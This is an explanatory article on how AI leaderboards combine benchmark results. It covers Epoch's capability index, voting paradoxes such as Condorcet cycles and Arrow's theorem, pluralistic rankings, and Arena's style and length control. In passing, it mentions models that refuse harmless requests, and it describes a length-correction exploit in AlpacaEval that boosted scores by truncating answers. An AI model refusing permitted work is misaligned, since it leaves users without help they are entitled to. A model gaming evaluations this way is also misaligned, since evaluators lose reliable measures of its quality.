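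The change moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. Its main benefit is that Epoch can now state how likely one model is to be more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues put the chance that Astra is the more capable model at 72% when compared with Claude Opus 5.5 and 99% when compared with Claude Fable 5.1.

These probabilities reflect thin and noisy data, but not the possibility that two models are on a par in Ruth Chang's sense.

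A technical weakness of the new version is that its probability distribution for scores cannot produce exactly 100%, so Epoch enters a perfect score as 99.9%. Tim H (2026) drew attention to the effect of this choice in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The choice matters because the calculation uses the logarithm of a score's distance from 100%, which makes 99.9% as far from 99.99% as it is from 99%.

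### The case for one capability

The main argument for a single score is that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlations, which equal 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and are near 0 if the orders are unrelated. Across 17 benchmarks, the median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for those in different categories. If abilities such as coding and mathematics were unrelated, the correlation between categories should be much lower.

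Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones, as Epoch acknowledges. Almost any benchmark will rank a 2025 model above a 2019 one, which inflates the correlations but doesn't help a buyer choose between two models from the same month.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to look for a common factor. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains. The first sum captured about half the variation. All its weights were positive, and the twelve largest ranged from 0.19 to 0.30, so no single benchmark dominated it. Epoch filled in many missing results with estimates based on similar cases, which may have made the scores look more orderly than they were.

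The fitted capabilities also reproduce the scores well. In Ho and colleagues' data, they accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. But the capabilities were fitted to those same scores, so this does not show how well they would predict new ones.

A strong common factor might reflect something other than ability, such as model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a public leaderboard of open models and found a dominant factor that seemed to stand mainly for size. When Kearns treated size as a separate cause of ability, this factor disappeared and the remaining abilities predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better. The analysis is hard to repeat for the models at the top of the ECI because developers rarely publish the size of their leading commercial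 models.

### Claudiness

The second sum in Epoch's analysis was barely distinguishable from noise, but its weights formed a recognisable pattern. They were positive for tests of computer use and office work, and negative for tests of video understanding, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The author first described the pattern as being good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and perhaps at maths. A colleague who saw the list said it described Claude. The five highest-scoring models on this sum were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's.

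Ho and colleagues found similar differences in the errors of their fit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. On GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's models did better.

A related split appeared among much newer models in September 2026. Epoch also calculates a model's capability from the benchmarks in a single field, using the difficulties and slopes from the general fit. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software. Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics, meaning its maths results were what Epoch would expect from a model with a general score of 170.

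Epoch's method allows only positive slopes, so if two models differ in capability, the more capable one has the higher expected score on every benchmark. When Astra scores higher in mathematics and Fable scores higher in software, the fit therefore attributes one of those results to noise.

### Adding people to the scale

The problem with using a single capability score is much clearer when people take the same tests as AI models. Most people solve nearly all the ARC-AGI puzzles but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the reverse. Giving each person and each model one score cannot reproduce both results.

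In 2026, researchers outside Epoch extended the index to four skills: fluid intelligence (mostly abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long practical tasks) and legacy question answering (older tests). They scored each AI model and each group of people on every skill, and let each benchmark draw on the skills in different proportions. At the end of August, the best models were probably ahead of every human group on science, including committees of experts. On fluid intelligence, they were probably ahead of the average person but behind experts.

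Four skills predicted withheld scores much better than one did. However, the researchers had results for only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark. Repeated runs of the calculation produced two different sets of skills until the researchers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at everything. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed some of the human groups differently. The evidence for more than one skill is therefore much stronger than the evidence for these particular four.

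### Correlation and value

Even if scores on all benchmarks rose together across today's models, that correlation would not show that the skills matter equally to a user. Floor area and the number of bathrooms rise together across houses, so one figure for "size" summarises both quite well. But a family that needs a second bathroom cannot use a larger living room instead.

The school choosing between Coder and Tutor is in the same position. Coding and teaching may be strongly correlated across hundreds of models, and a model several years newer will probably be better at both. But these two models differ in exactly those skills, and the correlation does not help the school decide how much to value good teaching.

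Fitted weights don't depend on how important a benchmark is either. A benchmark gets a steep slope if it separates models that do well on the other benchmarks from models that do badly on them. Suppose Epoch added an honesty test whose results were unrelated to all the others. Its slope would be close to zero, and a model could lie constantly without losing much on the index. The same would happen if more capable models lied more, since the slope cannot be negative. A designer who chooses weights by hand can at least give honesty a large weight because it matters.

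### Training for one skill

Suppose a model scores 50% on ten equally difficult benchmarks, each with a slope of 0.1. Its developer then trains it only on coding. Its scores on the two coding benchmarks rise to 80%, and the other eight stay at 50%, so its average rises to 56%. If the difficulties and slopes stay fixed, a simple least-squares fit, the type that Epoch used before the Bayesian version, gives the model the capability that predicts this average. Its index score therefore rises by

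ln(0.56/0.44) / 0.1 ≈ 2.4 points

The best models have gained about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so this equals about two months of progress. An index based only on the two coding benchmarks would rise by almost 14 points.

The new general score predicts 56% on all ten benchmarks, which is too low for coding and too high for everything else. The Bayesian version's credible interval would barely reflect these errors, because Epoch estimates noise separately for each benchmark but not for each model. A model with very uneven skills can therefore have nearly as narrow an interval as one with even skills.

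Epoch acknowledges that its index may give highly specialised models low scores even if they are very good in their own field, and may score models too high if their developers train for the benchmarks. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the index makes those models look closer to the leaders than they are.

Whether the example is realistic depends on how far training in one skill improves others. Epoch's article on Claudiness describes two extremes. In a "deep" world, a single ability determines performance on very different tasks, so a model that improved at coding would also improve on the other eight benchmarks and deserve its higher index score. In a "contingent" world, the skills are separate, and scores rise together only because customers want models that can do everything and developers pay to improve each skill.

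Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The article treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent one, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It says developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, though that spending could also produce skills that carry over to other tasks.

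If skills are mostly separate, the common factor could change as developers' priorities change. Suppose many developers trained only for coding. Coding scores would rise without the others, and the correlation between coding and other scores would weaken. If only a few of the benchmarks tested coding, the next fit would probably treat much of the improvement as noise. If most of them did, the index would come to measure mostly coding, though it would still be called general capability.

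## Combining voters and tests that disagree

Weighted averages and fitted capability scores both depend on how far apart the models score on each test. A publisher who distrusts those distances can instead treat each test as a voter, using only its ranking of the models and combining the rankings with a voting rule. In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) proposed such rules for benchmarks and noted that ranking by average score may have created an illusion of progress.

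The rules come from social choice theory, the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. The theory also applies to vote-based leaderboards, whose users disagree with each other.

### Majority cycles

The most obvious rule is to put model A above model B if A does better on more than half of the tests. Suppose three tests rank three models like this:

| Test | First | Second | Third |
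|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Model A beats model B on tests 1 and 3, B beats model C on tests 1 and 2, and C beats A on tests 2 and 3. Majority rule therefore puts A above B, B above C and C above A, so no ranked list can match all three results. Whichever model the publisher puts first, another model beats it on two of the three tests. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in elections in 1785.

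Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found real cycles in data from HELM, a Stanford University project that evaluates language models. They used results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and treated different measurements of a model as the voters. On the formal logic questions, three models had these results, with lower figures better for time and length:

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Answer length (bytes) |
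|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. A search of different trios of measurements found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

The example also shows that majority rule ignores how much better one model did than another on each measurement. Most buyers would choose GPT-4, which answered 65% of the questions correctly, compared with only 40% for GPT-3.5. But GPT-3.5 wins the vote because it was 0.08 seconds faster and its answers were about a sixth of a byte shorter.

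### Arrow's theorem

Other voting rules avoid cycles, but the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that they all have some other defect. Applied to tests and models, Arrow's theorem concerns five requirements for a rule:

- It gives a result for every possible combination of rankings.
- The result is one consistent order of all the models, possibly with ties.
- If every test puts A above B, the result does too.
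- No single test always decides the order, whatever the other tests show.
- The order of A and B in the result depends only on how each test ranks A against B, and not on where any test puts C.

With at least two tests and three models, no rule can meet all five requirements. Majority rule fails the second, and sorting the models by one favourite test fails the fourth. The last, which social choice theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, causes the most trouble for real leaderboards.

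The theorem shows that every rule fails for some combination of rankings, but those rankings may not occur on a given leaderboard. If all the tests agree, for example, nearly any rule will work. The theorem also applies only to what *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) calls ordinal rules, which use just the order of the models on each test. A publisher who is willing to leave some pairs unranked can meet the other requirements by placing A above B only when A Pareto-dominates B.

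### How a third model changes the order

The Borda count is a popular rule that always produces a consistent order. With three models, it gives two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for last place. Suppose three tests rank the models A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A:

| Model | Points from three tests (A, B, C) | Points from two tests (B, C, A) | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
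| A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 |

B comes first. If the publisher removes C, A comes first instead, because it beats B on three of the five tests. The order changes even though A's and B's results stay the same and C, which loses to B on every test, could not have come first. Including C increases B's lead over A from one point to two on each of the two tests where C comes between them. On the other three tests C comes last, so it adds nothing to A's lead over B.

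Leaderboards that rank models by average win rate have the same problem. A model's win rate against one opponent is the share of tests on which it does better, and the leaderboard averages this share over all opponents. With n tests and m models,

average win rate = Borda points / (n(m − 1))

so the two rules give the same order. In the example, A's average win rate is 60% and B's is 70%. HELM has used average win rates, while MTEB, a benchmark for models that turn text into numbers for tasks such as search, uses the Borda count. Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, scores models on its HUMAINE leaderboard by the points each would expect from meeting every other model once, with half a point for a tie. With 27 models, the highest possible score is 26.

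Gordienko and colleagues found that adding a model reversed the order of two others in 44 of the 57 MMLU subjects. On world history, they ranked 15 models by their average rank on accuracy, time and length. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. When they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, GPT-3.5 moved up to fourth and Claude dropped to fifth. Llama 2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered only Claude's rank for time.

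Arena's order can change in this way too. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues note in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) that a Bradley-Terry fit gives the same order as the Borda count if it includes every user's verdict on every pair of models. Arena's weights are meant to imitate data in which every pair meets equally often. If 60% of users ranked three models A, B, C and the other 40% ranked them B, C, A, the fit would put B first, although most users prefer A to B. If C were withdrawn and Arena stopped counting C's battles, A would lead.

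### Adding scores instead of ranks

Averaging the scores themselves avoids the problem, because adding or removing C does not change A's average. Arrow's theorem applies only to methods that use nothing but the order of the models on each test, so it does not cover averages.

This escape works only if points on different tests share a unit. Suppose A scores 70 on one test and 40 on another, while B scores 60 and 45. A leads by 110 points to 105. If the second test's scale were three times as long, the same answers would give A 70 and 120 and B 60 and 135, so B would lead by 195 to 190. Choosing between these totals requires knowing how many points on the first test are worth one point on the second, which was the original question. Economists face the same difficulty when they try to add up people's welfare, because nobody has found a unit that makes one person's satisfaction comparable with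 another's.

Converting every test to a percentage gives the scores the same range but doesn't make the points equally valuable. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) points out that averaging these percentages rewards progress on easy tests more than on hard ones, because points on easy tests are easier to gain. Dividing each test's scores by their spread doesn't solve the problem either, because adding a third model can then once again change the order of the first two.

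Adding test results makes sense when the tests share a unit. They would if every test measured how many hours a model saved the same company, but few benchmarks measure anything like that.

### Diversity and stability

Zhang and Hardt measured how easily rankings change when tests disagree. They studied seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that average win rates. Their measure of diversity is 0 if all of a benchmark's tests rank the models identically and 1 if the rankings look random.

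To test the stability of the average-score benchmarks, the researchers replaced some answers in the marking keys with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on a test but should leave their order on that test unchanged, so it works like reducing the test's weight. They then used a computer to search for the amounts of noise that would change the overall ranking the most. For the win-rate benchmarks, they took the top fifth of the models and searched for the lower-ranked models whose addition would most disrupt that group's order.

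The more diverse a benchmark was, the less stable its ranking. The correlation between diversity and the share of pairs that changed order was 0.96 for average-score benchmarks and 0.61 for win-rate benchmarks, where missing results made diversity harder to measure. SuperGLUE, a set of fairly similar language tests, had a diversity of 0.13, and the worst case reversed 12% of the pairs. The Open LLM Leaderboard, whose six tests range from common sense to mathematics, had a diversity of 0.82, and the worst case reversed 54%.

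These worst cases are extreme, because the computer could randomise about 99% of a test's answers, which nearly deletes the test. But even when at least half of each test's answers stayed in place, 13% of pairs in the Open LLM ranking changed order and one model moved by 45% of the length of the table.

A publisher could make a benchmark's overall ranking perfectly stable by entering the same test 100 times, as Zhang and Hardt did for comparison, so stability isn't worth pursuing for its own sake. A diverse benchmark gives readers more information about the models, but its overall ranking depends more on the publisher's choices, which is a good reason to read the separate results.

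### When majority rule works

Arrow required a rule to handle every possible combination of rankings, but real measurements may never produce the combinations that cause trouble. Gordienko and colleagues looked for patterns in rankings that guarantee a consistent majority order. The best-known pattern is single-peakedness. Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be arranged along a line so that, in each ranking, models get steadily worse on either side of the top model.

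On MMLU's questions about human ageing, three versions of OpenAI's models had these rankings:

| Measurement | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (November) | GPT-4 (June) | GPT-3.5 |
| Time | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 (June) | GPT-4 (November) |
| Length | GPT-4 (June) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 (November) |

A different model wins on each measurement, but the rankings are single-peaked when the models are ordered November GPT-4, June GPT-4, GPT-3.5. Majority rule therefore produces no cycle, and it ranks June GPT-4 first, GPT-3.5 second and November GPT-4 third.

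The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that this always works with an odd number of voters. In the proof, the voters are ordered by where their favourites fall on the line, and M is the middle voter's favourite. The middle voter and everyone to their right prefer M to any model on M's left, and together they form a majority. The same argument applies to models on M's right, so M beats every other model and takes first place. The rankings stay single-peaked without M, so repeating the argument gives second place, then third, and so on.

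Single-peaked rankings rule out the cycle in the first example. With three models on a line, the one in the middle can't come last in any ranking, but in that example each model comes last on one test. Majority rule also compares only two models at a time, so a third model can't change their order. Majority rule therefore meets all of Arrow's requirements except the requirement to handle every combination of rankings.

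Gordienko and colleagues checked 3,486 combinations of models and measurements and found that 1,426 of them (41%) gave single-peaked rankings in all 57 subjects. This was true of 411 of the 415 combinations that used only measures of accuracy, but only 1,015 of the 3,071 that included time or answer length. The measures of accuracy differ mainly in how strictly they match the wording of an answer, so their agreement is unsurprising. A majority vote is most dependable when the voters are nearly identical, which is also when Zhang and Hardt found rankings to be most stable.

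Majority rule can work without single-peakedness. In an analysis of each subject separately, it gave a consistent order in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. But 60 of the 83 sets of models had only three to five members, and the helpful patterns became rarer as sets grew. A leaderboard with hundreds of models has far more possible cycles.

When a cycle leaves no model that beats all the others, the researchers recommend a shortlist, the smallest group of models in which every member beats every model outside the group. They tested this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a collection of machine-learning results. Majority rule ranked all the models on 40 datasets. On another 21, it gave no complete ranking, but one model beat all the others. On 18 of the remaining 19, the shortlist left out at least one model.

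### Disagreement that pairwise results hide

When the voters are people, the pairwise results can hide which users agree with each other. Haghtalab and colleagues give an example with six models, A to F, and two populations of users. In the first population, 60% of users rank the models ABCDEF and 40% rank them in reverse, FEDCBA. The second population consists of ten equal groups with these rankings:

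- ABCFDE, CBDFEA, CDAFBE, AEBFDC, BEDFAC
- ADEFCB, ADEFBC, BCEFAD, BCEFDA, ACDFEB

In each of the 15 pairs, 60% of users in both populations prefer the model with the earlier letter. A Bradley-Terry fit uses only these pairwise results, so it produces the same scores for both populations and ranks the models ABCDEF. More votes would not help distinguish the populations, because the fit ignores which votes came from the same person.

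Suppose every user tries the top three models, A, B and C, and keeps the one they like best. Everyone in the second population finds their favourite, but 40% of users in the first find only the three models they like least. Replacing C with F would give everyone in the first population their favourite.

Haghtalab and colleagues judge such lists by a standard called local stability. The top k models are locally stable if, for any model outside the top k, no more than 1/k of users prefer it to all the models inside. The idea is that if users share k places equally, a group larger than 1/k of them deserves a model it likes. In the first population, 40% of users prefer F to each of A, B and C. The limit for a top three is one third, so this list fails. The top two, A and B, pass because the limit for two places is one half. A whole ranking is locally stable if its top k models are locally stable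 for every value of k.

*Metritocracy* (Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to the choice of tests. Running every test is expensive, so some publishers use a smaller selection, such as the 24 tasks that BIG-bench Lite takes from more than 200. One of the paper's rules has the publisher set a group size. If the group size is ten, a model that comes first on 23 of 100 tests must come first on at least two of the selected tests. This protects specialised models from a selection that happens to leave out their field.

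### A leaderboard that represents its users

Haghtalab and colleagues build a ranking that is close to locally stable by selecting models in rounds. They first pick a few models that suit many users, then set aside the users who are already well served and pick models for the rest, repeating this until the list is full. One version makes lists of one, two, four, eight and so on models and joins them end to end, leaving out repeats. Another version adds one model per round.

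The proven guarantee allows up to about 16/k of users to prefer some outside model to everything on a list of k models, so it rules out nothing for lists of 16 or fewer. Joining the lists into a ranking loosens the limit about fourfold. In simulations, the method did much better than the guarantee.

In one simulation, Haghtalab and colleagues used Arena data to create a population with one group of users for each of Arena's 20 largest prompt categories. They could not run the method on Arena's existing votes, because it has to choose which pairs each user compares. Users' rankings of 20 leading models varied around the Bradley-Terry ranking for their category. When users within a group ranked the models very similarly, the overall Bradley-Terry ranking failed the stability test for the top four and top five. With moderate variation it failed only for the top five, and with a lot of variation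 it always passed. Both versions of the new method passed every time.

The failures were probably less serious than they sound. The likely cause was a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked sixth overall but first in two categories with 30% of the simulated users, above the limits of 25% for a top four and 20% for a top five. But the later Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, and most users who liked the preview would presumably have been happy with it. Local stability depends only on which model people prefer, not on how strongly, so a slight preference for an older version counts the same as a strong dislike of the whole list.

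### What the alternatives cost

A publisher can also respond to disagreement by splitting the leaderboard. In November 2025, Arena added eight boards for occupational fields, including law and medicine, and an Expert board based on the most demanding 5.5% of prompts. HELM has separate boards for safety, instruction following and languages other than English, according to Stanford CRFM's *HELM Capabilities* (2025). Separate boards are easy to understand, but readers have to look for them. On Arena's site, for example, the category filter defaults to "Overall".

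Separate boards also need a lot of votes. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the example of SQL, a database query language, which accounted for 0.6% of Arena's prompts. They estimated that a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so Arena would need around a million votes in total. Arena now has many more than that, but new models still have too few. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, has 4,255 votes, and at that rate about 26 of them would be for SQL prompts.

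Frick and colleagues therefore predict a ranking for each prompt. They took a small language model, replaced the part that produces words with one that produces a strength for each of 130 AI models, and trained it on up to 1.5 million Arena votes. The usual Bradley-Terry formula predicts votes from these strengths, but the strengths change with the prompt.

Arena's usual ranking is the special case in which each model has the same strength on every prompt. On 41,507 votes not used in training, this overall ranking predicted results somewhat better than guessing. Prompt-specific rankings improved on the overall ranking by several times as much as it improved on guessing.

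The researchers also built a router, a program that sends each prompt to the model with the highest predicted strength. It mostly used OpenAI's o1 for mathematics and a Google model for creative writing. In January 2025 the best version of the router scored 1,389 points on Arena, 25 more than the strongest model it could choose. At that difference, users would prefer the router's answer to that model's about 54% of the time. The gain was modest, partly because the best model overall was also a reasonable choice for most prompts.

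A buyer can combine the predictions for its own prompts into a personal ranking, and 100 to 250 prompts were enough to come close to a normal category leaderboard. The school choosing between Coder and Tutor could use the questions its pupils asked last year. But the scores are predictions, often for prompts that nobody has voted on, and adding a new AI model requires more training. The method also uses only the prompt, so two pupils who type the same question get the same ranking, even if one wants a hint and the other wants the full solution.

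A representative list can handle that kind of disagreement without anyone having to explain it, but each user has to make more comparisons, and the site has to choose them based on the user's earlier answers. In one run of the Arena simulation, 39,080 users made a median of 24 comparisons each, and some made as many as 95. The version that adds one model at a time needed a median of only five, but from 74,150 users. The method also assumes that people's preferences stay the same from one prompt to the next, which is doubtful for someone who asks for both code and poems.

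On a representative list for the first population with six models, F would earn a place in the top three even though 60% of users rank it last. Readers who take third place to mean third best would be misled, so the publisher should present the list as a set of models to try. Such a list is useful to someone who can try several and keep one.

The school can afford only one assistant for everybody, so it would probably learn more from a ranking based on its own prompts. But that ranking averages over the prompts, so the more often a kind of question appears, the more it counts. If pupils asked for help with code three times as often as for explanations, coding would count about three times as much, whether or not the teachers thought it should.

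## Style and length as part of quality or as bias

Even on a single prompt, one vote mixes several judgments. Suppose a pupil asks why a program never stops running. One model gives the correct reason in two sentences. The other writes a long, encouraging answer with headings and a numbered list of things to check, one of which is wrong. If the pupil votes for the longer answer, she may have found the list easier to follow, liked the encouragement or taken the length as a sign of care, and she may also have missed the mistake.

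A list that makes an answer easier to read is a good reason to prefer it, but failing to notice an answer's mistake is not. Readers may prefer a longer answer because it explains more, or only because it seems to. Leaderboard publishers have tried since 2024 to measure the effects of style and length and subtract them.

### Length in AlpacaEval

An early correction for length dealt with an AI judge instead of human voters. In AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers with a fixed set of GPT-4 Turbo answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked several models to answer normally, as concisely as possible, or with as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of the time against its own normal answers when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for detail, a difference of 41 percentage points from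 one sentence of instruction.

The researchers then used a regression to predict the judge's verdicts from the model, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length. They set the length difference to zero to estimate how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. GPT-4 Turbo's range narrowed to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. Several long-winded open models fell eight places.

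The correction also raised the rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, though with only 38 models the improvement could have been luck (p = 0.07). Arena had not yet adjusted its scores for length. Its voters may well have favored long answers too, in which case the correction helped because the AI judge's bias toward them was stronger.

Correcting for length made a new exploit possible. A developer could cut most answers to a few characters and keep in full only the good ones that were about as long as the baseline's. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness. GPT-4 answers altered in this way had a win rate of 3.7% before the correction and 25.9% after it. A penalty on large length effects reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

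### The style-control equation

Arena published its own correction, called style control, in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds that i beats j = (sᵢ − sⱼ) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The strengths sᵢ and sⱼ mean the same as before. The z terms are the differences between the two answers in length, headings, lists and bold text, and each coefficient γ measures how much voters favoured the corresponding feature. Arena estimates the strengths and coefficients together but publishes only the strengths, which predict how often each model would win if both answers had the same style.

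For each feature f, the calculation starts from

(fᵢ − fⱼ) / (fᵢ + fⱼ)

and then rescales the result so that the four coefficients are comparable. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or parts of words) differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

LMSYS fitted the coefficients with all four features and with some left out:

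| Features included | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length mattered most by far. The coefficient for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 once the fit included length, probably because answers with lists tend to be longer. Much of the apparent preference for lists was therefore a preference for length, or for something that comes with it.

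Take two invented models, Plain and Fancy. Fancy's strength is 0.2 lower, but its answer is one unit ahead on each of the four rescaled features. The log-odds that Fancy wins are

−0.2 + 0.249 + 0.031 + 0.024 + 0.019 = 0.123

which is a win rate of 53.1%. If the two answers had the same style, Fancy would win only 45.0% of the time. If Fancy always had this advantage in style, an ordinary fit would put it about 21 points ahead of Plain on Arena's scale. Style control would put it about 35 points behind.

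Length accounts for 43 of the 56 points that style adds in this example. For comparison, 31 points separated first place from tenth on the text board in mid-October 2026. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, found that the coefficients had stayed fairly stable.

### Which models moved

Style control changed many ranks in 2024, both on the overall board and on the board for hard prompts:

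| Model | Overall, before and after | Hard prompts, before and after |
|---|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The two small models fell furthest. Many people had wondered why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low, and style was a good part of the reason.

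A style feature with a large coefficient can have little effect on a particular model's rank. Controlling for length alone raised Claude 3 Opus only from 16th to 14th, while controlling for formatting alone raised it to eighth. The adjustment for each feature depends on its coefficient multiplied by how unusual the model's use of that feature is, so a feature with a small coefficient can still matter a lot to a model that hardly uses it.

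Style control began as a separate view of the leaderboard but had become the default for ordinary chat by August 2025, when Arena announced an exception for search. According to LLM Reference, a site that records model scores, it was still the default for the text board in October 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon's score of 1,527 therefore excludes the estimated effect of length and formatting.

### Length that comes with better answers

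LMSYS acknowledged that style control might remove real quality. A model that works through a maths problem step by step writes a longer answer and is more likely to get it right. If voters prefer that answer because it is correct, the regression may attribute some of their preference to its length.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard built from comparisons people made while using the company's chat application. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Waiting time raises the same problem, since users also tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects they took the delay as a sign of deeper thought.

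The firm's equation therefore controls for loading time as well as length and formatting. Controlling for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking, which reasons at length before answering, from second place to seventh. But on difficult prompts, Claude models with extended thinking beat the same models without it. So some of the preference for slow answers could be a preference for better ones, which the adjustment would also remove.

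Formatting can also reflect how a company sets up its service. Scale AI found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did not consistently use Markdown, the plain-text marks that chat applications turn into headings, lists and bold type. Controlling for Markdown alone raised o3 from ninth place to fifth. The adjusted rank is useful to a buyer who will ask for formatting anyway, but someone who used o3 without asking for it would have got the inconsistently formatted answers.

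### The same facts in a table

Suppose someone asks for a comparison of four phone contracts by price, data and length, and gets two answers with the same facts. One gives the twelve figures in a paragraph, and the other gives them in a clear table. Most people would choose the table, and they would be right, because they can find the cheapest contract with enough data at a glance.

Suppose someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. One answer says it depends on the dose and advises asking a pharmacist. The other has the same content in a table with bold headings and a "Risk level" row. The table doesn't help the reader decide, though it may make the answer look better researched.

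Researchers could separate the two effects by giving the table to one group and the paragraph to another, then asking both groups which contract is cheapest. If the group with the table answers faster or makes fewer mistakes, the table is useful. If they are only more confident, the table is persuasive but doesn't help them.

A vote contains neither measurement. LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting, which could show that a table causes people to vote for an answer. But if the researchers recorded only votes, the trials would not show whether people chose the answer because the table helped them or because it impressed them.

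A single coefficient therefore removes both effects. Suppose a table adds 0.4 to the log-odds of winning on comparison questions, where it is useful, and 0.2 on other questions, where it only impresses. Half of all prompts are comparison questions. Model A uses tables only for those, and model B uses them only for the others. A third model gives the same content without tables. A fit with one coefficient for tables would set it at about 0.3, midway between the two effects. In points relative to the third model, the scores would be roughly:

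| Model | No style control | One coefficient | Removing only persuasion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A, useful tables | +35 | +9 | +35 |
| B, impressive tables | +17 | −9 | 0 |

The control correctly lowers B's score, but by too much, and it removes most of A's deserved advantage. A keeps a little of that advantage because its tables win more votes than the average table. Separate coefficients for different kinds of prompt would help, but only if someone first decided which kinds of prompt a table is useful for.

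The actual LMSYS and Scale AI equations would treat the table differently. LMSYS adjusted for length, headings, lists and bold text but not tables, so the model's score would keep any appeal the table had beyond its effect on those features. Scale AI counts Markdown elements of every kind, so it would probably treat the table as style and subtract its estimated effect.

### Whether to adjust at all

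The objection to style control is that voters saw both answers and chose the one they liked. If they liked it partly for its layout, then layout was part of what they wanted, and removing its effect replaces their judgment with the publisher's. The regression also can't determine which features to control for, because a large coefficient shows that a feature influences votes but not whether it should. Arena could add a term for spelling mistakes, which voters presumably dislike, and its scores would then give no credit for correct spelling.

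LMSYS conceded that what counts as a confounder, meaning something that distorts the comparison, is partly a matter of interpretation. It mentioned words associated with refusing a request as one possible style feature. Including that feature would protect models that refuse dangerous requests from voters who resent the refusal, but it would also protect models that refuse harmless requests.

The reply is that a score without style control also contains a value judgment, because it lets a model make up for worse content with extra length. The votes determine how much length offsets how much content, but no voter chose that tradeoff as a policy. Long answers also take time to read and cost more for companies that pay by the token, while Arena's voters pay nothing, so a buyer could reasonably want a different tradeoff.

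A more practical argument for the adjustment is that buyers can change length and much of the formatting by asking. In the AlpacaEval experiment, one sentence was enough. Buyers have little reason to choose a model for its long answers if other models will write long answers on request, whereas no instruction will reliably make a model correct. The argument is weaker for a model's judgment to use a table only where it helps. It is also weak for the school, whose pupils would have to know what kind of explanation to ask for.

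Each side is right that the other has made a value judgment, so which score is better depends on how it will be used. A company that feeds answers into its own software, where nobody sees the bold type, should prefer the style-controlled score. Someone who will read the answers directly has more reason to look at the ordinary score as well. Publishing both helps, but most readers will see whichever one the publisher makes the default.

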